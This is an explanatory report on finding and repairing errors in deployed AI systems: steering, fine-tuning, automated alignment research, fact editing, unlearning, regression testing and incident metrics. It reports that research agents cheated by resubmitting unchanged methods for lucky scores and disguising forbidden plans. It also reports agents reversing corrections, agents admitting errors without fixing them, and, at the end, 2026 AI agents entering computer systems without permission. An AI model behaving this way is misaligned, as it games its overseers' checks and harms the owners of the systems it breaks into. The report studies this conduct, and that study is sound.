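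An operator with access to the model's activations can change them instead. Zavattari's team trained one probe to detect whether a request was clear and another to detect whether the model was about to ask a question. When both probes gave a positive result, their software shifted the activations once towards acting and let the model continue. The supervisor then stepped in 9, 0 and 2 times in the three runs with Qwen2.5-3B. Total failures, including those in episodes that the supervisor did not watch, fell from 91, 86 and 95 to 24, 17 and 16. But the agent acted without asking on a few more of the unclear requests (11, 8 and 9 of about 100, up from 8, 6 and 5), which can do more harm than a needless question. The fault stays in the weights and returns if anyone turns off the steering.

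### Further training on corrected examples

Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the correction needs no extra software while the model runs. The developer collects inputs that triggered the error, pairs them with the right answers, mixes in examples of good behaviour that should stay the same, and continues training. The model may learn a cruder rule than the developer intended. For example, an agent often corrected for asking needless questions may stop asking questions altogether.

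Zavattari's team tested this by using the supervisor's interventions as training data. The supervisor was a fixed rule standing in for a human. Two people, including the first author, judged samples of the same episodes and agreed with the rule almost every time. The researchers trained five models on the corrections in two ways, changing either all the layers or only those around the point where shifting the activations had made the agent act instead of ask. To pass, a model had to need at most half as many interventions and at most half as much supervisor effort, counting both watching and stepping in. It could lose no more than 10 of about 100 justified questions and no more than 5 points on a short test of general ability.

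| Model | Training only the located layers | Training all layers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Passed in 3 of 3 runs | Failed in 3 of 3: too few justified questions |
| Gemma 2 2B (one run) | Failed: never asked anything | Passed |
| OLMo 3 7B | Failed in 3 of 3: too few justified questions | Passed in 3 of 3 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | Failed in 3 of 3: lost 51 to 92 justified questions | Passed in 2 of 3 |
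| Phi-4 14B | Passed in 1 of 3 | Passed in 3 of 3 |

Each model responded well to at least one of the two methods, but the two rules that Zavattari and colleagues wrote down for predicting the better method both failed on new models. The study also covers only five of the 13 model families the team considered, because the others always asked, never asked or could not keep to the reply format.

### Searching for a training fix automatically

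Developers usually need many rounds of trial and error to find examples and a training method that work. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) gave this search to an AI agent, which reduced sycophancy, political bias and one type of *jailbreak*, a prompt that gets a model to break its rules. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) extended the idea to ten failures, including sycophancy, jailbreaks, deception, invented claims, privacy violations and overconfidence.

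For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research and the other agents' results, wrote down a method, and trained a small model (2 to 7 billion parameters) for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program then scored the model on three to five benchmarks, and the agent tried again. The agents could not use benchmark questions or answers from a stronger model as training data. The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the training achieved:

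Share closed = (score after − score before) ÷ (best possible score − score before)

A model that rises from 60% to 80% closes half the gap to 100%. The researchers combined the share of the gap closed on each benchmark using a geometric mean. Because a geometric mean multiplies the shares, a method that helped on three benchmarks and did nothing on the fourth scored zero.

On all ten failures, the agents' top-ranked method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The best methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they reduced the failure in almost all cases in longer simulated conversations. The improvements were partial. For sycophancy, the full set-up closed 23% to 29% of the gap in Chen and colleagues' comparisons.

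They also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, who had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had each published on one of the failures. The humans had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and their ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. However, the agents could use the score from each attempt to improve the next, while the humans submitted a single proposal without feedback. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 methods, compared with about four human ideas per failure, so luck inflates it. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison. In another experiment, which avoids part of the problem, they started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose the direction in 30 others. Both groups did about equally well.

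The agents sometimes cheated. A monitoring system flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these, the agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a better score by luck. In others, they imitated a benchmark's format or disguised a forbidden plan. None of the flagged attempts became a method that the paper reports.

In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the best result, from a dataset of only about 2,400 examples, scored 65% in an audit of all ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

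Nobody knows whether these corrections last. Chen and colleagues did not test whether they survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a commercial model might well undergo next. Their check on general ability is also lenient. It rejects a method only if the model is clearly worse at mathematics, college-level knowledge or following instructions, so it misses small losses in those skills and any loss in others. Above all, the agents need a benchmark for the failure, and a company doesn't have one when its customers report a new kind of failure. The version on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog is titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but the paper's own title sensibly limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures.

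### Editing a single fact

Fine-tuning is a blunt way to correct one wrong fact. ROME, a method that Meng and colleagues published in 2022, changes a single matrix instead. Every layer of a language model has a *feed-forward block*, which processes each token separately. The block turns the token's activations into a longer list of numbers, the *key*. It then multiplies the key by a matrix W to get a *value*, which it adds to the activations. ROME treats W as a lookup table from keys to values. In the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", the key at the word "Tower" produces a value that makes "Paris" more likely as the next word.

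To move the tower to Rome, ROME first searches for a value v* that makes the model answer "Rome". It then changes W so that the tower's key, k*, produces v*:

New W = W + (v* − Wk*) × (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ ÷ ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

C summarises the keys from a large sample of ordinary text. When the new W multiplies k*, the last two terms cancel and the result is v*, as intended. For any other key k, the value shifts by (v* − Wk*) × s, where

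s = (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk ÷ ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

The edit leaves other subjects nearly unchanged only if s is close to 0 for their keys. If the key for "Louvre" gives s = 0.1, the Louvre's value moves by a tenth of the change made for the tower. C⁻¹ helps by giving less weight to patterns that many keys share. MEMIT (2023), by the same group, was designed to edit many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. Some other methods train a second network to predict the weight changes. Others, as *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes, keep the weights the same, store corrections outside the model, and look them up when needed.

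Researchers test whether an edited model gives the new answer to the original question, gives it to rephrasings of that question, and keeps its old answers about similar subjects. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, score the first test as the increase in the new answer's probability divided by the largest possible increase. If the probability of "Rome" rises from 0.02 to 0.95, the score is 0.93 ÷ 0.98, or about 0.95. The editing method ROME averaged 0.99 on this test in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters.

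### What else an edit changes

A model of this type reads from left to right, so the key at "Tower" is the same whether the sentence continues "is in" or "was built by". The edit therefore pushes the model towards "Rome" in both cases. In *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) edited three models with MEMIT and then asked about a different property of the edited subject. The models preferred the new answer, which was irrelevant to the question, in 70% to 75% of cases, compared with 2% to 6% before the edit. The increase was much smaller for questions about other subjects, from 10% to 16% before the edit to 18% to 21% after it.

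Ye and colleagues argue that methods of this kind cannot easily give reliable guarantees about behaviour. An edit sets the model's answer to a few sentences, and countless different models would give that answer but behave differently elsewhere. Which of them results depends on the method's design and on details that nobody chose for this purpose, such as the step size that most ROME-like methods use when they search for v*. That step size is so large that v* ends up far outside the model's normal range. MEMIT-LTI refines MEMIT by adding constraints, based on research into how models recall facts, specifically to reduce this over-application. When Ye's team reduced the step size, plain MEMIT did better than MEMIT-LTI on every measure.

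The same study also found that edits can work better than earlier tests suggested. Those tests asked edited models to complete a sentence that depended indirectly on the new fact, and the models usually failed. Ye and colleagues put such questions to the models as a user would in a chat, where the models tend to reason step by step. With ROME, Qwen3.5-9B scored 66 out of 100 for answers consistent with the edit, compared with 6 without the edit. Most answers got either full marks (57%) or none (24%). With MEMIT, more capable models did better. The largest of these models has only 9 billion parameters, and a language model graded the answers, although its grades agreed closely with those of human readers.

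Occasionally a single edit severely damages the whole model. In *KnowledgeDebugger*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) used ROME to edit an older model, GPT2-XL, so that it would place China in Antarctica. The model's *perplexity*, which rises as it assigns lower probabilities to ordinary text, increased 50-fold. The formula's denominator was about a thousand times outside its normal range, which made the change to W enormous. Two comparable edits to facts about Sri Lanka and Germany did no visible harm. Earlier researchers had linked such collapses to subjects of one token at the start of the sentence, like "China" here.

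Damage from repeated edits adds up because each edit changes weights that earlier edits and other facts rely on. As an illustration, if every edit independently spoiled one unrelated answer in 1,000, a thousand edits would spoil about 63% of them. According to *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), Yang and colleagues found in 2025 that edits can succeed less often when they are made one after another, and also when users ask natural questions and the model answers freely. A general exam may not reveal the damage. In *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?* (2025), the worst method, ROME, lowered Llama 3 8B's accuracy on the multiple-choice exam MMLU by only 1.17%. Ye's team found most of the harm in questions about the edited subject, and MMLU has few questions about any particular one.

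### Where a fact is stored and where to edit it

ROME edits a layer chosen by *causal tracing*, a way of finding where a model stores a fact. The investigator runs the model on a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and records the probability of "Seattle", which was 0.923 in one example from Hase's paper. Adding random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle" cut the probability to 0.001. The investigator then repeats the noisy run but restores the original activations in a few neighbouring layers. If the probability recovers to 0.5, for example, those layers have restored (0.5 − 0.001) ÷ (0.923 − 0.001), or 54%, of what the noise removed, so they seem to carry much of the fact.

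Hase's team found that tracing where a model stores a fact hardly helps predict which layer to edit. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J and edited each one at nine different layers. Many facts seemed to be stored in layers that ROME and MEMIT don't normally edit, yet the edits still worked. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%. At ROME's usual layer, edits were slightly less successful for facts that tracing located there. The team also tried other editing methods and variants of the task, such as erasing or strengthening facts, but tracing never explained more than another 3.2% of the variation.

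Hase and colleagues suggest that information builds up from layer to layer, so an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. Similarly, the shop's extra line in the system prompt overrides the stale page without removing it. An example from Benz and colleagues fits Hase's account. In GPT2-XL, words linked to South Africa first became likely as Elon Musk's birthplace at layer 39. After a ROME edit to "Germany", the new answer was already the most likely word at layer 24, so the model was not processing it like a fact it had learned in training. Hase and colleagues tested short English facts in two older models, and they warn that other kinds of knowledge could behave differently.

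Later work has mostly supported them. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* describes a case where a successful edit seemed to confirm a location that was wrong. Benz and colleagues found that tracing could point to different layers when one fact was reworded, such as layer 16, 12 or 20 for the Eiffel Tower. In Zavattari's agents, changing activations at one location reversed the agent's decision in 72% to 100% of needless questions, but training the layers around that location was the better method in only one of the five models. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, similarly found no fixed set of weights that a developer must change to remove knowledge.

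### Unlearning

Overriding an answer isn't enough when the information itself must be removed from the model, such as a private phone number it has memorised. *Unlearning* methods change the weights so that the model stops reproducing selected training data, using much less computation than retraining. The usual tests examine only the model's output, so they can't show whether the data is gone or only hidden.

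In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) built models in which they knew which weights held the data. They continued training two open models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, on the personal details of invented people. For each of six groups of people, training could change only a chosen 5% of most of the weights. They then applied three unlearning methods and measured precision as how often a weight that held the data had changed more, or more clearly in reverse, than a weight that did not, where guessing gives 0.5. The best method, SimNPO, which trains the model away from the unwanted answers, scored 0.515 on the smaller model's email addresses, even though it had almost stopped the model from reproducing them.

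The researchers next trained the models a little further on other people's details, then asked up to 200 times for each detail the models were supposed to have forgotten. Models treated with two of the methods, including AlphaEdit, a descendant of ROME, leaked a large part of the email addresses. Those treated with SimNPO leaked fewer, and those treated with a simple method for which Boglioni's team had specified exactly which weights to change leaked the fewest. For numerical details such as phone numbers, however, SimNPO prevented leaks as well as the simple method did.

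Location may therefore matter more for removing a fact than for overriding it. According to *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024), an edit that acts only where the model reads a fact out leaves the fact in the activations, and an attacker may find another way to extract it. Editing where the model looks the fact up should be harder to get around. But the most durable method in Boglioni's test used information that developers don't have about ordinary models, and Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that a memory may be spread over many weights in such models. They suggest confining sensitive data to chosen weights from the start.

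The experiment matters even when nobody is attacking the model, because the training that brought the data back was ordinary instruction training, which developers also use when they update a model. A company could make a model unlearn something, then partly undo the unlearning in a later update without noticing.

### Retraining with the cause removed

The most thorough remedy is to remove the bad data or reward signal and retrain from a point before it had any effect. Boglioni and colleagues call this the most straightforward way to remove personal data but rule it out because training a large model is expensive. Retraining costs much less if the cause entered in the last stage of training, because the developer needs to repeat only that stage.

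Retraining affects everything the model learned from the cause, including behaviors nobody has noticed yet. But it produces a different model, so customers have to retest whatever they built on the old one. It can also be incomplete, as with OLMo 2, or come too late for the next model, as with the goblins in GPT-5.5.

| Remedy | Typical speed | Reach | Typical side effect | How the error can return |
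|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback | Minutes to a day | Everything in the update | Loss of the update's improvements | A later release contains the same defect |
| Instruction in the system prompt | Minutes, plus tests | Requests that carry the prompt | Changes in other behaviour | The model ignores the line, or someone deletes it |
| Filter | Hours to days | Errors that the filter detects | Blocked good replies | A new wording gets past it |
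| Further training | Under an hour for a small model, much longer for a large one | The whole model | Loss of good behaviour close to the error | Later training may undo it; few researchers have tested this |
| Weight editing | Minutes | One fact, and often other answers about its subject | Wrong answers about the same subject, and rarely collapse | Indirect questions or later edits bring back the old answer |
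| Unlearning | Hours to days | The selected data | Some loss of general ability | Ordinary further training brings data back |
| Retraining without the cause | Days for a late stage, months for a whole large model | Everything learned from the cause | A different model, which customers must retest | The process that made the bad data runs again |

### Checking that a repair holds

To check a correction reliably, developers first need a test in which the unrepaired system fails at the rate seen in use. Zavattari's team noticed that OLMo 3's error rate in their test did not match the rate they had recorded earlier, which led them to a bug in their software. The software had misread the model's replies, making the unrepaired model look worse than it was and every correction look more effective.

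Next, the engineer needs *held-out cases*, inputs that played no part in making the repair. The shop could collect 40 wordings of the refund question, use 20 while working on the problem and save the other 20 to check the repair. The cases need to be varied as well as numerous. When Chen and colleagues let their agents optimise against only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests.

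A *regression suite* is a fixed set of inputs that the system should handle correctly, which engineers run again after every change. The most informative cases are often close to the error, because repairs tend to do damage there. For the Eiffel Tower, these would be questions about its height and its builder. For the agents, they were unclear requests where the agent should have asked a question. The Gemma 2 model that never asked anything handled every clear request correctly, so only the unclear ones revealed the problem. If a repair involves training, engineers should also run the whole repair more than once, since Phi-4 passed in one run and failed in two others with the same method.

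Tests for old errors should stay in the test suite permanently, because a later correction can reintroduce those errors. Zavattari's harness repair had stopped the agents from asking the same question twice. When the researchers later trained all the layers of Qwen2.5-3B to stop needless questions, repeated questions returned in 9 to 15 of every 100 episodes, this time because of the model's weights.

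Test suites are usually too small to check for rare errors. The shop needed 29 correct replies in a row to test for an error in one reply out of ten. For an error in one conversation out of 1,000, the same calculation gives about 3,000 conversations without the error. A company can collect that many through a *gradual release*, which gives the repaired version to a small share of users first. A service with 300,000 conversations a day could collect 3,000 in one day from 1% of its traffic and, if the error reappeared, withdraw the new version before the other 99% saw it. The company should compare these users with others on the old version during the same hours, because the mix of customers and questions changes from week to week.

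With a gradual release, a company still catches only the problems it measures and waits long enough to see. A trial with short sessions would have missed the bug that deleted Claude's reasoning, and the flattering version of GPT-4o had done well in OpenAI's A/B test.

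## How are diagnosis and correction measured in running services?

A gradual release can show whether one repair works, but a company has to time and count the stages of its response in the same way for every error to know how well it handles errors in general.

Suppose the shop's chatbot first gave the wrong refund period on April 1, to a customer who didn't notice. The complaint about the mixer arrives on June 10. The shop adds the line about 30 days to the system prompt on June 11, and an engineer finds the old page on June 14. On June 20 the engineer finishes deleting every copy of the page and confirms with new questions that the answers are right.

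| Measure | Period it covers | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | From the first error until a person or an alarm notices the problem | 70 days |
| Time to mitigate | From the first error until a measure stops the known symptom | 71 days |
| Time to diagnose | From the first error until someone identifies the cause | 74 days |
| Time to full repair | From the first error until the cause is gone and tests confirm it | 80 days |

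All four intervals start at the first error. If the shop measured them from the complaint, it could report that it had mitigated the error in one day, and its figures would leave out the ten weeks of wrong answers before the complaint. Starting at the complaint is easier, though, because the shop can find its first wrong reply only if it has kept its logs.

Some companies finish one stage, such as correction, quickly and another, such as diagnosis, slowly or never. OpenAI mitigated GPT-4o's flattery about three days after the rollout began, but its explanation of the cause was still tentative in its longer account of the incident.

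Other useful measures are proportions. The *share first reported by people* is the share of known errors that a customer or employee noticed before any automatic alarm did. The *recurrence rate* is the share of repaired errors that come back within a fixed period, such as 90 days. The *regression share* is the share of repairs that break something else. The recurrence rate and regression share are unreliable when a company has made few repairs. If none of 20 repaired errors comes back, the true recurrence rate could still be as high as 14%, because a 14% rate would produce that result about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05).

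### Microsoft's incident records

Microsoft, which rents out OpenAI's models through its cloud services, has published some of these measures. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) covers hundreds of thousands of incidents that Microsoft recorded in its generative AI services between June 2020 and February 2024, and the same number from its other cloud services. This period runs from GPT-3 to GPT-4, when many of the generative AI services were new.

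| | Generative AI services | Other cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents first reported by people | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| False alarms among monitors' reports | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| Different monitors per 100 incidents that monitors reported | 25.9 | 74.4 |
| Average time to mitigate, in normalised units | 1.12 | 0.65 |

Mitigation took 72% longer in the AI services, but company policy kept the actual times confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether it took hours or days.

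Chen and colleagues attribute the large share of incidents reported by people partly to the age of the services, 45.9% of which were still in development or preview. Microsoft had also adapted many of its monitors, the programs that watch a service and raise alarms, from other kinds of service. Engineers had to pass 14.3% of the incidents reported by people to another team, compared with 9.3% of those reported by monitors, and they mitigated the monitors' incidents faster. A monitor's ticket typically names the affected service and links to a troubleshooting guide, which helps explain this. But monitors may also tend to catch problems that are easier to identify, such as a crashed server rather than a decline in the quality of answers. If so, adding monitors would speed up the response less than the comparison suggests.

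The times also depend on priorities. Low-severity incidents took the longest to mitigate, because engineers left them until they had time. A company that neglects many trivial problems and responds quickly to serious ones can therefore have a longer average time than one that treats all incidents alike.

The researchers also classified a smaller set of severe incidents by hand. In 49.8% of them, the service was slow or partly unavailable, and in 35.7% someone could not deploy a model or other resource. The model answered normally but gave bad output, as it did to the shop's customer, in only 14.5%, so most of what the study measured was ordinary cloud problems.

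Bugs in code caused 21.5% of the severe incidents, but engineers ended only 7.6% of them by changing code. Even if every code change fixed a bug, about two thirds of the incidents caused by bugs must have ended some other way. A code change has to pass through tests and a release, which takes too long when customers are waiting. Engineers more often improvised (22.4%), for example by blocking one abusive user, or rolled back a change (15.2%). In another 19.7%, the service recovered without any action. These figures don't include repairs made after an incident ended. A company that measures only time to mitigate can therefore appear to improve while unrepaired causes accumulate.

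*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025), a newer and narrower Microsoft study, examined all 156 high-severity incidents between April and June 2025 in a service that runs language models. Monitors detected about 74% of them, and about 28% required a hotfix, an urgent software patch. In many others, engineers sent traffic elsewhere, moved work to other machines or added capacity. The share that monitors missed, about 26%, is lower than the earlier study's 38.3%, but this is weak evidence of improvement because the two studies selected their incidents very differently.

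The study breaks down all 156 incidents by web error code, and 115 of them were server failures with code 500. So apparently none was a silent failure, and the 74% figure describes only how well monitors catch failures that produce an error code. Engineers had classed 27 of the incidents as serious but left them for business hours, so the recovery times for those 27 would include nights and weekends.

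### Failures that return no error code

In the study by Chen's team, one Microsoft monitor raised an alarm when more than 4% of a service's calls failed within an hour. Anthropic's routing bug of August 2025 at first sent 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. At that rate, the bug would not have triggered such an alarm even if the software had counted bad answers as failures. A lower threshold would catch more problems but also cause more false alarms, which already made up 11% of the monitors' reports.

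Error codes can also point to the wrong cause. According to Tech Trenches, a practitioner's blog, for about fifty minutes on June 2, 2026, users of OpenAI's Codex received errors indicating that they had sent too many requests. The actual cause was a broken rate limiter inside OpenAI.

Asking a deployed model the same questions every day can reveal a silent decline in its performance. Tech Trenches describes LiveNerf, an open-source tracker that tests Claude Opus 5.5 on 78 hard questions daily through Claude Code, alongside a control model. On October 24, 2026, Thariq Shihipar, who had just announced that he was leaving the Claude Code team, asked in a post whether Opus 5.5 had become "dumber". LiveNerf had detected no change up to October 23 and had no result yet for the time of the post.

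A small daily test is also slow to detect a modest decline. If a model answers 60% of 78 questions correctly, chance can give the daily score a standard error of up to 5.5 percentage points. Detecting a drop of 3 points could take about two weeks. Anthropic's limit on the length of replies, which lowered one test score by 3%, was in force for only four days. LiveNerf also fixes Claude's effort setting, so it would have missed the lower default of March 2026.

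### Why average recovery times mislead

Companies often report the mean time to recover, which is the total length of all outages divided by their number. Suppose a service has nine outages of 10 minutes and one of 10 hours. The mean is (9 × 10 + 600) ÷ 10 = 69 minutes. But a customer who arrives during an outage will probably land in the long one, because it accounts for 600 of the 690 minutes of downtime, or 87%. In the long outage she waits 300 minutes on average, and in a short one 5 minutes. Her average wait is therefore 0.87 × 300 + 0.13 × 5, or about 262 minutes. In general:

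Average remaining wait = mean of the squared durations ÷ (2 × mean duration)

In the example, this is 36,090 ÷ 138, or 262 minutes again. The point comes from *Meet Alice. Alice is impatient*, a 2026 blog post by the Amazon engineer Marc Brooker. The effect, which statisticians call the inspection paradox, arises because a company counts each outage once, while its customers collectively run into a long outage many times.

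Brooker gives the example of a service whose median outage lasts 30 minutes but where one in a hundred lasts 10 hours or more. Under his assumptions about the other outages, the mean is just over an hour, and he puts what customers experience at around six hours. That figure is the average full length of the outage a customer encounters. By his own formula, the customer arrives halfway through on average and waits about three hours, still well over twice the mean.

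The choice of measure affects what a company decides to improve. In the example with ten outages, an automatic restart might cut the nine short ones from 10 minutes to 1. This lowers the mean from 69 minutes to 61 but saves customers only 81 minutes of downtime in total. Halving the long outage saves 300 minutes and cuts the average wait from 262 minutes to 117. The median, which some engineers prefer because extreme cases don't distort it, stays at 10 minutes when the long outage is halved.

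When errors are silent, nobody is waiting for the service to recover, so the number of bad answers matters more than the time taken to fix the problem. Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests an hour. A bug that spoils 16% of the answers, the rate in the worst hour of Anthropic's routing bug, produces 1,600 bad answers in an hour. A bug that spoils 0.8% for 24 days produces about 46,000, although it may never look like an emergency.

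### Recovery as a part of reliability

Researchers have begun to include recovery in general definitions of AI reliability. Pan and colleagues list *recoverability* as one of six dimensions, alongside consistency, robustness, predictability, safety and governability (whether people can audit and constrain the system). They suggest measuring recoverability by the mean time to detect a failure, the mean time to recover from it, and the share of rollbacks that succeed without a regression, but they don't report these values for any AI product.

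*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines twelve metrics for consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and tests 15 models on two benchmarks. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose but reliability improved only slightly. None of the twelve metrics measures recovery time or repair. The closest is fault robustness, the agent's accuracy when its tools fail divided by its normal accuracy. An agent that completes 80% of its tasks normally and 60% when some tools time out scores 0.75. This measures how well the agent copes with faults in other software, but not the repair of defects in the agent itself.

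Another of their metrics, outcome consistency, does bear on diagnosis. It is the average over all tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed when a task is repeated several times. Suppose two agents both succeed 80% of the time on 100 tasks. One always fails the same 20 tasks and scores 1. The other fails each task one time in five and scores 0.36. The agents have the same accuracy, but the first agent's failures are much easier to investigate because an engineer can reproduce them at will. As with the shop's stale page, though, a low consistency score doesn't prove that the errors are scattered.

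*MTTR-A* (Or, 2025) adapts mean time to recovery (MTTR) to systems of several agents. It measures the time from when the system detects that its agents are no longer working coherently to when they are again. This leaves out the time before detection, which was most of the delay in the shop's case.

To test the measure, Or used 200 runs of a small program that searched news articles. The program declared a fault when the best article matched the query poorly, and sometimes at random. It then chose one of four responses, such as retrying a tool or going back to an earlier state, and simulated how long that response would take. The median recovery took 6.2 seconds. Simulated human approval took a median of 12.2 seconds, but no human was involved, so this figure reflects the simulation's settings. The experiment shows that a program can record such times, but not how long real agents need to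 recover or whether their answers are right afterwards.

Or also misreads one result. With an average stable period of 6.7 seconds between faults and a recovery time of 6.2 seconds, the system would spend about 48% of its running time on recovery, but he concludes that it spent about 8%. The 8% is one minus the ratio of recovery time to stable time, which is the paper's lower bound on the share of time the system is working.

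### Do agents correct their own errors?

An agent can sometimes undo its own mistake before an engineer gets involved. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) tested this on errors that agents had made without being prompted to. They ran ten open-weight models on simulated customer service, scripted requests and tasks in everyday apps, and picked 129 points just after an agent had made a mistake. For example, one agent had switched on roaming for the wrong phone line, and the software had reported that the change succeeded. Twelve models then continued from the same points with different amounts of help.

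An agent *corrected* an error if it reversed the wrong change. For a *complete recovery*, it also had to finish the task without damaging anything else, and in customer service it had to tell the user about the mistake. The table shows the share of attempts that achieved each result.

| What the agent learned about the error | All models: corrected | All models: complete recovery | GPT-6.1-sol: corrected | GPT-6.1-sol: complete recovery |
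|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2% | 2% | 21% | 16% |
| That an earlier action was wrong | 2% | 2% | 21% | 15% |
| Which action was wrong | 2% | 2% | 27% | 16% |
| What it had changed and how to repair it | 11% | 5% | 43% | 27% |

The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol, ran only on the 75 errors in customer service and scripted requests. The totals include errors that no agent could have fixed. Of the 129 errors, Dokme's team had worked out a successful repair for 57, proved that 15 were impossible to repair, and could not settle the rest. GPT-6.1-sol's two environments contained 37 errors with a known repair, and it recovered completely from 54% of them when it had a repair plan. This result measures how well an agent follows repair instructions, and is only weak evidence of how often it would notice the mistake and fix it alone.

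For most models, knowing which action was wrong made almost no difference to how many errors they corrected. GPT-6.1-sol was an exception in customer service, where it corrected 24% of errors unaided and 37% when it knew which action was wrong. Even a failure attribution method with perfect step accuracy would identify only the wrong action, and the agents also needed to know what that action had changed and how to reverse it.

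Agents are usually scored on whether they complete the task, and that score missed many of these problems. In the app tasks, 40 of the 84 attempts that passed the test left the original error in place, including some with a duplicate payment. Some models admitted a mistake without correcting it. With a repair plan, the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b told the customer about the error in 61% of its customer service attempts but corrected none of the errors.

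Dokme and colleagues also measured a kind of recurrence rate by counting corrections that an agent later undid. With a repair plan, agents undid corrections in 13 of 84 corrected attempts on scripted requests, 4 of 58 in customer service and 1 of 26 in the apps, or about 11% overall. In a separate control, the researchers' software made the correction, and agents still undid it at least once in 20 of 180 attempts.

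The researchers followed 30 runs on scripted requests step by step to see how long the error could still be repaired. In nine runs, the mistaken action itself made repair impossible, so detecting it even one second later would not have helped. In 14, the agent could still have repaired the error at the end of the run.

These results come from simulated users and from selected, mostly simple errors, typically a single wrong value or change. In the main study, each model had one attempt per error and condition. Most attempts continued from another model's mistake, so they don't show how well an agent recovers from its own mistakes.

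### One score or one for each component

People may benefit more than agents do from knowing which part of a system failed. If a chatbot's quality depends on both its search and the model that writes the answers, a single score can't show which one is at fault. For example, if the score is search quality multiplied by answer quality, a search of 0.9 with answers of 0.6 scores 0.54, and so does a search of 0.6 with answers of 0.9. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Hong Kong, Guo (2026) proves more generally that identifying the faulty stage in a system with k stages requires at least k separate continuous scores.

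Guo also tested this on scores that developers use. RAGAS, a common evaluation tool, has a "faithfulness" score meant to measure whether an answer sticks to the documents that the search supplied. On 500 questions, this score fell from 0.88 to 0.71 when Guo removed the best document from the search results, and to 0.74 when she used a weaker model to write the answers, so an engineer who sees it drop can't tell which part to repair. A score from another tool, ARES, which is based only on the documents, fell from 0.92 to 0.59 with the worse search and only to 0.89 with the weaker model.

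In a small experiment, 24 practitioners received test reports on a system with two planted faults: outdated documents, and answers that departed from the documents. When the report gave RAGAS scores, three practitioners identified both faults, and 18 wanted to repair the answer-writing model first. When it gave separate scores for each stage, 21 identified both. But all of them saw the separate scores second, so some of the gain could come from practice.

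Guo's other experiment avoided this problem by assigning 32 people to different reports. Nine of the 11 people with separate scores found both faults, compared with 3 of the 11 with RAGAS scores and 4 of the 10 with no scores. She reports a p-value of 0.012 for the difference between the two kinds of score, which is below her threshold of 0.017, but a standard exact test on these counts gives about 0.03, which is above it. The difference is in the same direction as in the first experiment, but the experiment would need to be repeated with more people. Neither experiment measured how long the practitioners took or whether their repairs worked.

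### What public records leave out

Public collections of AI incidents mostly contain written accounts of what happened. Pan and colleagues point out that these collections rarely include *exposure*, the amount of use during which the errors occurred, such as hours of work or number of tool calls. Without it, nobody can tell whether ten reported errors came from a thousand conversations or a billion.

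Companies testing self-driving cars in California had to report each *disengagement*, when a car left autonomous mode, and the miles their cars drove, so disengagement rates can be calculated. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 disengagements between December 2017 and November 2019. The rate per mile fell for Cruise and Pony AI and stayed flat for Zoox. Waymo's rate seemed to fall slightly, but its monthly counts varied so much that the decline could be chance. Counting disengagements without mileage would have ranked the companies differently. But the records don't show which software change stopped a particular kind of disengagement from recurring.

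For chatbots and coding agents, no public dataset records when each error began, how many people it affected, who noticed it, what caused it and what the company changed. None records whether the error came back or whether the change broke something else. Companies could log most of this, but until they publish such data, outsiders cannot calculate a recurrence rate or a regression share for ChatGPT or Claude.

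## How long did it take to find and contain the AI agent break-ins of 2026?

Companies did publish some of these dates for one group of failures in 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each acknowledged that its AI agents had entered computer systems without permission, mostly during tests. In the table, "by" marks the latest possible date and a dash marks a stage without a firm date.

| Event | Noticed | Traced to the responsible AI system | Disclosed | Corrected | Recurred |
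|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, July 11 to 13 | By Hugging Face by July 13; by OpenAI on July 19 | July 20 | By Hugging Face on July 16; by OpenAI on July 21 | Test blocked on July 20, main model shut down by July 29, some training paused in August | Yes, in a different form, on September 20 |
| OpenAI's agent and Australia's Medicare portal, June | August | By September | To the Australian government in September | — | — |
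| Anthropic's misconfigured tests of Claude, April to July | By July 30 | By July 30 | July 30 | Some tests and riskier training halted for several weeks | Unclear: Anthropic disclosed another case in September |
| Google's test of Gemini, May | By September | By September | Google confirmed it in September | — | — |

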